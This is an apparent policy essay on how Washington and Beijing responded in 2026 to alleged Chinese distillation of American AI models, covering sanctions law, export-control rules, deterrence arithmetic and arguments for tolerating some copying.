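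The case shows that PAIPA can reach a buyer who did not carry out the theft. The law also covers the chief executives and directors of the organizations involved. Sanctions are mandatory once the president finds that a foreign party meets the conditions, but the president does not have to make that finding. The bigger obstacle to using PAIPA against distillers is that it applies only to trade secrets, and a model's ordinary answers may not qualify.

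Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) avoid that problem, because the president can define which conduct to punish. CNAS and Just Security both call for an order aimed specifically at distillation. It could forbid American companies to sell AI models' answers or computing power to a named developer without freezing everything the developer owns. If the government did freeze a developer's property, the freeze would automatically cover any company the developer owns at least half of, so creating new subsidiaries would do little to help it avoid the freeze.

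A sanctioned company might argue that its model's answers are exempt from sanctions. IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption when he blocked an order against TikTok. No court is known to have decided whether a model's answers qualify.

### From accusation to action in 2026

In January the administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to Chinese commercial buyers. It began deciding licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accusations a month later.

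The White House set out its position on 23 April in a memorandum called NSTM-4. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains, the administration promised to share information about distillers with American companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The first three commitments are defensive, while the last could lead to punishment, though the administration set no deadline and named no sanction.

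The following day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Diplomacy can help against resellers, many of which run their servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. Singapore's police could investigate stolen payment cards under local law, regardless of the government's view of distillation.

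In Congress, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, reached the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would also have to document any help from foreign governments, and the State Department would publish a list of the attackers. The Commerce Department and its partner agencies would then have to vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could freeze their property but would not have to. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

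The bill's most useful requirement may be an investigation of what distillation contributes to each company's models, which is not publicly known. The findings would still depend partly on information from the American developers, but Congress could question the officials who made them.

Just Security expected supporters of H.R. 8283 to try attaching it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). H.R. 8283 had apparently not become law by 15 November, when a student journal article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), was still urging the government to pass it. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will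 lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The advisory of 8 September named six companies but recommended only defensive measures for American developers. A bill introduced in October also focused on defence. It would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

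Other proposals would restrict the sale of Chinese models in the United States. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill that would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from those models. These measures would apply whether or not a developer had distilled anything. Chinese developers would lose little revenue directly, since few of them sell to the Pentagon, but the measures could persuade American contractors to stop building on Chinese models.

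### The November rule on remote computing

A rule on chips hurt Chinese developers more than any other US action in 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also covers chips already in use if their owner starts serving such customers.

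The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with a similar score, almost three times the threshold. The rule counts chips in linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between them.

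Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American buyers. The rule had some immediate effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October.

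The rule does not directly prevent distillation. A developer that buys answers from Claude uses Anthropic's chips but probably seldom needs hundreds of them at once, and Anthropic cannot know it is serving a Chinese company if the account is in a false name. The rule does make the answers harder to use, because the developer still needs chips to train its own model on them.

It also formally abolished an export classification that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 to control certain model weights. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the classification. Export law no longer has a category specifically for model weights, though stealing them is still a crime.

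### Why no distiller has been listed

Zhou found that the Commerce Department had listed no company for distillation by mid-October. Hansen was still calling for such listings in mid-November, and none was publicly known by early December. A committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The administration held off because it feared raising tensions with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) also links the delay to Trump's meeting with Xi.

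The case against DeepSeek concerned its support for China's military and intelligence services. If the administration would not list the company on those grounds, it was unlikely to do so over distillation, where the law is less clear.

The truce is only part of the explanation, since the United States sanctioned the Chinese entities connected with Ding in October. The remote-computing rule was potentially much more damaging to Chinese AI companies than a listing, yet it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. One difference is that the rule applies to every Chinese company without accusing any of them. China may tolerate a general restriction more easily than a public charge of theft against one of its best-known companies, though this is a guess about both governments' motives.

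Better defences by American developers have also reduced the pressure on the government to act. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that these defences might make immediate government intervention less necessary, though his remarks were not official policy.

### When punishment deters

Just Security argues that developers' own defences cannot change a distiller's incentives, because the benefits are high and there is almost no penalty. A simple condition shows when a penalty would be enough. Let V be the value of distillation to a company, C its cost, L the loss the company would suffer if punished, and p the probability of punishment. Distillation pays as long as

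V > C + pL

so to deter it, the government must raise p above (V − C) / L.

Suppose distilled answers are worth $50 million to a company and cost $5 million to obtain, roughly the highest estimate of what MiniMax's alleged requests up to February would have cost. If a listing would cost the company $500 million, its expected loss exceeds the $45 million net gain only if the probability of being listed is above 9 per cent (45/500). These figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

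| Assumption | Value | Cost | Loss if punished | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50 million | $5 million | $500 million | Above 9% |
| Hidden reasoning makes the answers less useful | $10 million | $5 million | $500 million | Above 1% |
| Account checks make access more expensive | $50 million | $25 million | $500 million | Above 5% |
| The company can replace most of what it loses | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million | Above 90% |
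| A listing costs the company little | $50 million | $5 million | $40 million | No probability is high enough |

Developers' defences and government penalties therefore reinforce each other. If a developer makes its models' answers less useful for training, even a small risk of punishment may deter a company from collecting them. But severe penalties achieve little if companies do not expect to face them. The US government probably taught Chinese companies that the risk was low when it approved more than 100 listings and then held them back.

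The risk of being listed deters a company from distilling only to the extent that distilling increases that risk. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being listed for military links even if it never distills, and a 35 per cent chance if it does. Stopping would lower the risk by only 5 percentage points, less than the 9 needed in the starting case. To change a company's behaviour, American officials have to convince it that they will leave it alone, or at least treat it better, if it stops.

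#### The case of Zhipu

Zhipu is the closest thing to a real test of the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military through AI. A year later Zhipu went public in Hong Kong, so being on the list had not cut it off from investors. Anthropic and the three US agencies have since accused it of distilling American models on a large scale.

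If those accusations are true, being on the list did not stop Zhipu from getting American models' answers. That is weak evidence of whether the threat of a listing would deter Moonshot or MiniMax, which still have something to lose. Zhipu had already been listed for another reason, and nobody had told it that giving up distillation would get it off the list. Its L was therefore close to zero for a second listing, but not for blocking sanctions, which could cut it off from American investors and banks.

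Direct obstacles seem to have affected Zhipu more. According to The Business Times, it missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new limits on computing could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also describes the chip rule and the developers' defences as a combined threat.

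These reports rest on anonymous sources, and GLM-5.5 might have been late anyway. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in late November instead. Still, the pattern fits the condition. In 2026 the United States made distillation less valuable and harder to do, while the risk of punishment stayed close to zero.

### China's answers

China's commerce ministry gave its fullest reply on 27 July, after the threat of sanctions. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the American approach "AI hegemony". The spokesperson added that Chinese models had come out around the same time as leading American ones, and that some led the world in certain fields.

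The timing argument, like the Moonshot employee's reply about Kimi K3, does not rule out that a new Chinese model was trained on an earlier American model's answers. The ministry made a stronger point when it said that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Those companies have no reason to defend distillation itself, but sanctions on Moonshot or DeepSeek could leave them unsure whether they may keep using the models their products depend on.

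The ministry warned that China would take "all necessary measures" against American actions that substantially undermined its interests. It did not say which actions would qualify, so China can let a small sanction pass without appearing to back down. In September, after the three agencies published their advisory, China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

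China has several ways to carry out such threats. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law covers people and organizations that help make or carry out discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organizations. The government can freeze their property in China and forbid transactions with them. These penalties would not hurt Anthropic much, since it does not sell Claude in China. Apple or Tesla would have far more to lose, though neither is involved in the dispute.

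#### Rare earths

China's strongest leverage comes from rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The United States has little capacity to separate the heavier ones from their ores and few reserves to cover a long interruption in supply, according to research that Just Security cites.

China used this leverage in 2025 in a dispute over the Entity List. On 29 September the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced much wider controls on rare earths, which also covered some products made abroad with Chinese materials. It said it would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. The ministry called the controls a legitimate way to protect national security and denied that they were a ban, but it complained that the Affiliates Rule had hit thousands of Chinese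 companies. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, and each government suspended its measure for a year.

That episode probably explains much of the American caution over DeepSeek. The deterrence condition also applies to Washington, which must weigh the gains from a listing against the risk of losing materials that its carmakers and arms manufacturers need. China's leverage will weaken as other countries build mines and refineries, which each supply interruption gives them another reason to do, but building them takes years.

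#### Keeping technology and people in China

China also tries to stop its own AI technology from leaving. Its commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, the ministries added technology for personalized recommendations, which TikTok depends on. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs and had moved to Singapore. The ministry would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

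China's 2023 Counterespionage Law also lets the state security authorities temporarily bar citizens from leaving the country if their departure might endanger national security or seriously damage the national interest. *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. If the report is accurate, the Chinese government shares the American worry that engineers will pass on what they know, and is more willing to restrict their movements.

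These controls seem inconsistent with Chinese companies' habit of publishing their best models' weights for anyone to download. They make more sense as an attempt to keep the people and methods that will produce the next model. They also weaken the ministry's complaint that American restrictions are hegemonic, since both governments restrict technology in which they think they lead.

### Escalation or restraint

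The plan in Just Security has three phases. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and refuse licences to supply them by default, with an exception to allow talks on AI safety to continue. If the companies kept distilling, the president would declare an emergency under IEEPA and stop American cloud companies from giving them computing power for training. The government could also freeze the property of executives and engineers who took part, and of the resellers that supplied the accounts. In the last phase, it would impose blocking sanctions on the AI companies themselves and penalise foreign data centres that kept serving them.

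Each step would come with published conditions for lifting it, such as dismantling the networks of false accounts. These conditions are the plan's best feature because they give a company a reason to stop. CNAS proposes a similar sequence but would begin with blocking sanctions on resellers and a ban on selling services to the AI developers.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the concerns about H.R. 8283, gives practical reasons for holding back. It argues that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a private contract could determine who faces federal sanctions. The report recommends a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. It also warns that officials could put a company on the public list mainly on the word of its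 American competitors, and says Congress should require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

The second recommendation would be particularly valuable given that the September advisory got dates wrong. The government can easily correct an advisory, but a company it wrongly sanctions may permanently lose customers and suppliers.

Escalation would also affect American companies. Cloud providers would have to check customers for links to listed developers, and Just Security acknowledges that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open models. The Treasury could license those firms to continue, but each exception would preserve some of the sanctioned company's influence. Sanctions also cannot recall models that a company has already released. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model on Claude's outputs and published the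 weights, others can learn from that model without using Claude themselves.

Supporters of escalation reply that doing nothing also has drawbacks, and that the president's freedom to delay sanctions gives him leverage. The argument about leverage is less convincing because neither government has published any agreement in which a Chinese company gave up distillation to avoid sanctions. The list of more than 100 companies seems to have helped protect the trade truce instead.

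The first phase of the Just Security plan is probably its weakest. An Entity List designation may not stop a company from buying answers, and since November the chip rule has already restricted much of the overseas computing that a listing would have left open. Sanctions on resellers that use stolen cards and access keys would be easier to justify and less likely to provoke China into restricting rare earths, because China has more reason to retaliate on behalf of Alibaba than a shop selling Claude accounts. Resellers can reopen under new names, so sanctions would mostly raise the price of access. Raising it still seems worthwhile under the deterrence condition, especially while the government is unwilling to punish the developers themselves.

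## Arguments for tolerating some of it, and their limits

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and threatened sanctions, but it had imposed none by early December. Whether this was toleration depends on why it held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* defines tolerating something as thinking it wrong but having a stronger reason to leave it alone, up to some limit. A government therefore tolerates a way of taking AI capabilities if it knows about the practice, objects to it and chooses not to punish it.

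Toleration requires an objection, so it differs from approval. OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss-20b lets anyone train on the model's output, so OpenAI has nothing to tolerate when a Chinese company does so. Toleration also requires a choice, so prosecutors who cannot reach a hacker in Shanghai are not tolerating him. The US decision to hold back more than 100 Entity List additions falls somewhere between toleration and inability, because the government could have listed the companies but feared China's response. The encyclopedia describes a similar arrangement between groups of roughly equal power, who put up with each other because conflict would be worse. Such an arrangement may end once one side grows stronger.

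Tolerating some espionage does not require anyone to lower their defences. Anthropic can keep closing false accounts even if Washington never punishes the companies behind them. China also has to decide what to tolerate, since it objects to American spying on companies such as Huawei.

### The American precedent

One argument for toleration comes from history:

1. The United States industrialized partly by taking British technology in defiance of British law.
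2. Britain tried to stop this and failed, but went on prospering.
3. China is now roughly where the United States was then.
4. The United States should therefore put up with some Chinese copying.

The first premise is well supported. By 1774 Britain had made it a crime to export textile machinery or emigrate as a textile mechanic, according to IPWatchdog's *Was America's Industrial Revolution Based on Trade Secret Theft?* (2017). Samuel Slater, who had supervised an English cotton mill, broke the law by sailing to America in 1789. He had memorized the workings of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, and in 1790 he opened Rhode Island's first water-powered cotton mill (Smithsonian Magazine, *How Industrial Espionage Started America's Cotton Revolution*).

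Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British textile mills about twenty years later and brought home the design of the power loom. Klein (2019), in *The Spies Who Launched America's Industrial Revolution*, writes that Lowell took no notes and memorized what he saw, but according to a Macmillan history textbook, he secretly made detailed drawings. With the mechanic Paul Moody, Lowell improved the loom and in 1814 built a mill that turned raw cotton into finished cloth under one roof.

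The early American government encouraged people to take technology from abroad. In 1791 Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton proposed rewards for people who brought in "improvements and secrets of extraordinary value". Thomas Digges, a friend of George Washington, handed out 1,000 copies of Hamilton's report in Britain and Ireland to recruit textile workers. Recruiters risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and Klein reports that Digges went to jail repeatedly. The Patent Act of 1793 let Americans patent technology they had taken from abroad but barred foreign inventors from getting American patents.

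The second premise is weaker. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the British controls, and found that the policy became more contradictory and "incapable of enforcement". Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and dropped the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Britain therefore mostly did not tolerate the copying. It punished the people it could catch and eventually gave up the controls. Britain prospered for decades, but the United States overtook it in manufacturing before 1900, so a British official might have drawn the opposite lesson.

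Slater's case is also a poor match for most of what American developers complain about. Arkwright had lost his patents by 1785, so Slater mainly brought the know-how of an experienced employee, which American and Chinese law now both let workers take to a new job. His case is therefore a precedent for hiring a rival's engineers but not for hacking its systems to steal model weights. Copying was also slower then. Lowell's mill opened 29 years after Edmund Cartwright patented his first power loom, whereas a Chinese developer today may need only a few months to match an American model. The history is a good reason for American officials to be less indignant, but it is little help in deciding how much copying they should accept.

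### What East Germany gained by spying

The economic argument for toleration has two premises. The first is that copying spreads useful technology without taking it away from its original owner. The second is that a country that copies tends to neglect its own research, which makes it less of a threat than it seems. If both are true, the leading country loses little by tolerating some espionage.

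The best evidence comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies and universities and relied on them more as Western governments tightened their export controls. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates what East Germany gained. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) took 189,725 pieces of information that informants had sent between 1970 and 1989, recorded in a surviving Stasi database, and sorted them by keyword into 16 industrial sectors. They then checked whether East Germany caught up faster in the sectors it had spied on more. They measured this by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

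When the flow of Stasi information about a sector rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany in that sector narrowed by about 7 per cent over the next three years. The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to change anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already in place in 1970. The effect was slightly larger. The information also did not predict West Germany's productivity relative to 18 other countries, which suggests that the narrowing did not just reflect changes in West German productivity.

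The 2020 version concludes that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version implies a figure of about 6 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the benefit came from very few items. The Stasi gave its top mark to only 2.8 per cent of the items it graded, and these had by far the clearest effect.

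The study provides some support for both premises. The spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity or patenting, but East German patenting fell in the sectors that received more stolen information. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

However, East and West German companies mostly sold in separate markets. Glitz and Meyersson acknowledge that spying could hurt the victim's productivity if both countries competed in the same market. Moonshot and Anthropic do compete for the same customers, so American developers have more to lose than West German manufacturers did. China may also have more to gain than East Germany had. Stolen information helped East Germany most in sectors that were already close to the West German level, and Chinese AI is only months behind American AI.

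Copying also probably does not weaken Chinese research as it did East German research. East German planners could move engineers from research to imitation, but Chinese AI companies compete with one another and have published original architectures during the alleged distillation. Fudan University predicts that an American crackdown would push Chinese developers to innovate faster. If so, Americans who want to preserve their country's lead have a reason to tolerate some distillation. But the prediction comes from critics of the crackdown, and faster innovation would have to outweigh the loss of American models' answers.

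### What enforcement can cost

Supporters of toleration also argue that enforcement harms people who have taken nothing, including researchers the United States needs, and that in minor cases this harm outweighs the benefit. Their main example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022.

The department never published a full list of cases. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77, of which only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly a third concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had not disclosed Chinese funding or positions. Almost nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of all defendants, a low share partly because some cases were still pending and some defendants were in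 China, where the authorities could not arrest them.

The China Initiative's cases against researchers went especially badly. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding ties to a Chinese university. After the jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because it concluded that it could not prove the charges. But the initiative also covered serious espionage cases, including those of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, and Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer. When the department ended the initiative, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, denied that prosecutors had been biased but accepted that grouping the cases together had created a harmful perception of bias.

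Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. The study also tracked departures through the addresses on published papers, and counted 900 scientists leaving in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The China Initiative began in 2018, so it cannot explain the whole increase, and the pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably contributed. Still, the survey is good evidence of widespread fear.

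Such departures could do great harm to American AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 researchers from China made up 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than Americans did. A scientist who leaves out of fear can legally take years of experience to a new employer. A poorly targeted campaign against espionage could therefore transfer more knowledge to China than some of the thefts it prevents.

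This argument counts against criminal cases about paperwork, which did most of the damage, but not against all enforcement. Sanctions on a company that uses stolen payment cards, for example, need not frighten professors. Toner recommends that the law let AI companies vet and monitor staff who handle their most sensitive secrets, which state employment laws may discourage. She wants this done with "a scalpel" to avoid driving away foreign researchers. She also warns that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for instance by taking staff away from detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks.

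Some American politicians question whether the public should pay for enforcement at all. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) reports that, at the hearing where Toner testified, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the government should spend its time helping AI companies that may be working against the American people. If a theft threatens only a company's profits, the company can reasonably pay much of the cost of preventing it. Whether the public should pay is harder to decide if the stolen model is dangerous.

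### Would a smaller lead be safer?

The argument from stability is the most ambitious of the four, because on this view some taking could benefit the United States itself:

1. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI may attack before that happens.
2. Copying makes the rival's lead smaller, and spying makes it easier to see.
3. A smaller or more visible lead is less frightening.
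4. Tolerating some of both therefore reduces the risk of an attack.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend something close to the first premise in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Spying is part of it, since a state must know what its rival is building before it can threaten to stop it. But they still want strict security for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, and do not recommend letting rivals take them.

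In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons and warned that a policy of sabotage could itself cause a conflict. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. If they do not expect such a system to decide the competition, an American lead probably frightens them less than the argument assumes.

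The history of the atomic bomb shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a smaller lead. Theodore Hall, a physicist who passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, later said he had feared an American monopoly. Historians usually estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The two countries never fought a nuclear war, which fits Hall's reasoning. But some historians think the Soviet test of 1949 also made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South the following year.

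A smaller lead could also make the leader less careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a comfortable lead so that it can slow down for safety at critical moments. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013.

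In their model, two teams race to build a powerful AI, and one is ahead by an amount Δ. Each team chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Caution slows a team down by the same amount. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. To overtake a leader whose caution is s, the follower must reduce its own caution to just below s − Δ. That is worthwhile only if

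s − Δ > (1 − e)s

so the leader can stay in front only by keeping its caution at or below Δ / e.

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and hostility is at its maximum of 1. The leader chooses a caution level of 0.4, giving a 40 per cent chance that its AI is safe. If a theft halves the lead, that chance falls to 20 per cent. If toleration also halves hostility, the chance returns to 40 per cent. In this model, copying makes the world safer only if it reduces hostility by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Nobody has shown that Chinese distillation has made the two governments less hostile, and American reactions to it suggest the reverse. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that treating too much technology as a security matter could split the world into rival blocs.

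Spying to find out what a rival can do is easier to tolerate than spying to copy its technology. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly spy satellites. Each accepted being watched because otherwise it could not trust the other to comply. An agreement on AI might need something similar, and the 2015 promise on hacking does not rule it out, because it covers only theft meant to help companies. Even this kind of spying can add to the danger, since Armstrong and colleagues found that risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But verification seldom requires more than a model's test results, which a state can learn without taking the model's weights.

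### What toleration could cost

A developer has less reason to fund its next model if it expects rivals to copy it. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development from 2024 onwards. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month until a rival matches it, then $30 million a month afterwards. If the rival takes seven months, the model earns $1.2 billion in its first year, which is enough to make a profit. If the rival takes only four months, the model earns $840 million that year, which is less than it cost to develop.

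These numbers are invented, and the important question is how much of the lead distillation removes. Even without distillation, Chinese developers would catch up through their own research, published papers and hired staff. No American developer is publicly known to have cancelled a model because of distillation, so the loss of investment remains a prediction.

Military use is a harder objection to dismiss. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that some researchers working on distillation had ties to the armed forces or the defence industry, while others were developing distilled models for surveillance, policing and cyber operations. The papers do not show how well these systems work. A Chinese military laboratory can also build on open-weight models without taking anything, so toleration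 would matter most for abilities that no open model yet has.

Distillation may also remove safeguards, since it tends to copy a model's skills without its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, states that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites an American developer's finding that the model can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu may have reached that level mainly through its own work, but five months still gives hospitals and banks little time to fix the weaknesses such a model can find.

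Faster progress makes each month of lead more valuable. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the British government estimated in mid-2026 that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. At that rate, an eight-month lag means a fourfold difference in capability instead of a twofold one. A theft that erased the lag would therefore transfer much more capability than it would have a few years earlier. Wildeford adds that as AI does more AI research, a copied model can also help its new owner build the next one.

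### American companies that use Chinese models

American businesses already benefit from the models that their government accuses Chinese companies of building with answers from American models. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another system, built on Alibaba's Qwen, summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told two House committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing because they had downloaded the models' weights.

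The committees' Republican chairs published these details on 20 November 2026. They found that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination. They compared the situation with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace, and warned that removing the models later could also take years (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

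The chairs also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That conclusion goes beyond the published evidence, but if it is true, Airbnb and DoorDash are getting for free some of the capabilities taken from Anthropic and OpenAI. This supports the claim that copying spreads benefits, since some of the beneficiaries are American. But it does not compensate the developers, who have to compete with a free product that their own models helped to create.

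Dependence is a real danger, but probably a smaller one than the Huawei comparison suggests. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others. China cannot recall weights that Airbnb already runs on servers in the United States, though it can withhold later versions. The committees also note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Companies that need the newest models would be more exposed than those using an old one to summarize phone calls.

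Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that when the committees questioned DoorDash in the summer, Chinese industry experts called the request politically driven and said such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. War on the Rocks describes a similar split in Washington, between people who want to keep Chinese models out of American infrastructure and software engineers who rely on them. Both camps could support punishing new distillation while letting companies keep the models they already have, though sanctions on the developers might still deter their American users.

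### Where to draw the line

If governments tolerate some taking, they need a limit. It could depend on the method, the capability taken, the state's involvement or the scale. Three imaginary cases show how differently these would work:

- A Chinese start-up hacks a badly protected server and copies a small American translation model.
- A large Chinese company collects 50 million answers from an American coding model through false accounts.
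- An employee of an American developer copies an unreleased model that can mount serious cyberattacks and gives it to a private Chinese security firm.

No government is known to have ordered any of them.

| What the government would punish | Translation model | Coding model | Cyberattack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and insider theft | Punish | Tolerate | Punish |
| Taking dangerous capabilities | Tolerate | Depends on its hacking skills | Punish |
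| Taking by or for a state | Tolerate | Tolerate, unless a link emerges | Tolerate, unless a link emerges |
| Taking on a large scale | Tolerate | Punish | Unclear, since it is a single file |

A limit based on method is the easiest to enforce. Hacking and insider theft are already crimes in both countries, and developers can often tell from their own records how someone got in, although the best intruders may go unnoticed for years. But under this limit, stealing a translation model would be as serious as stealing a cyberweapon, and using false accounts to distill a model's hacking skills would be tolerated.

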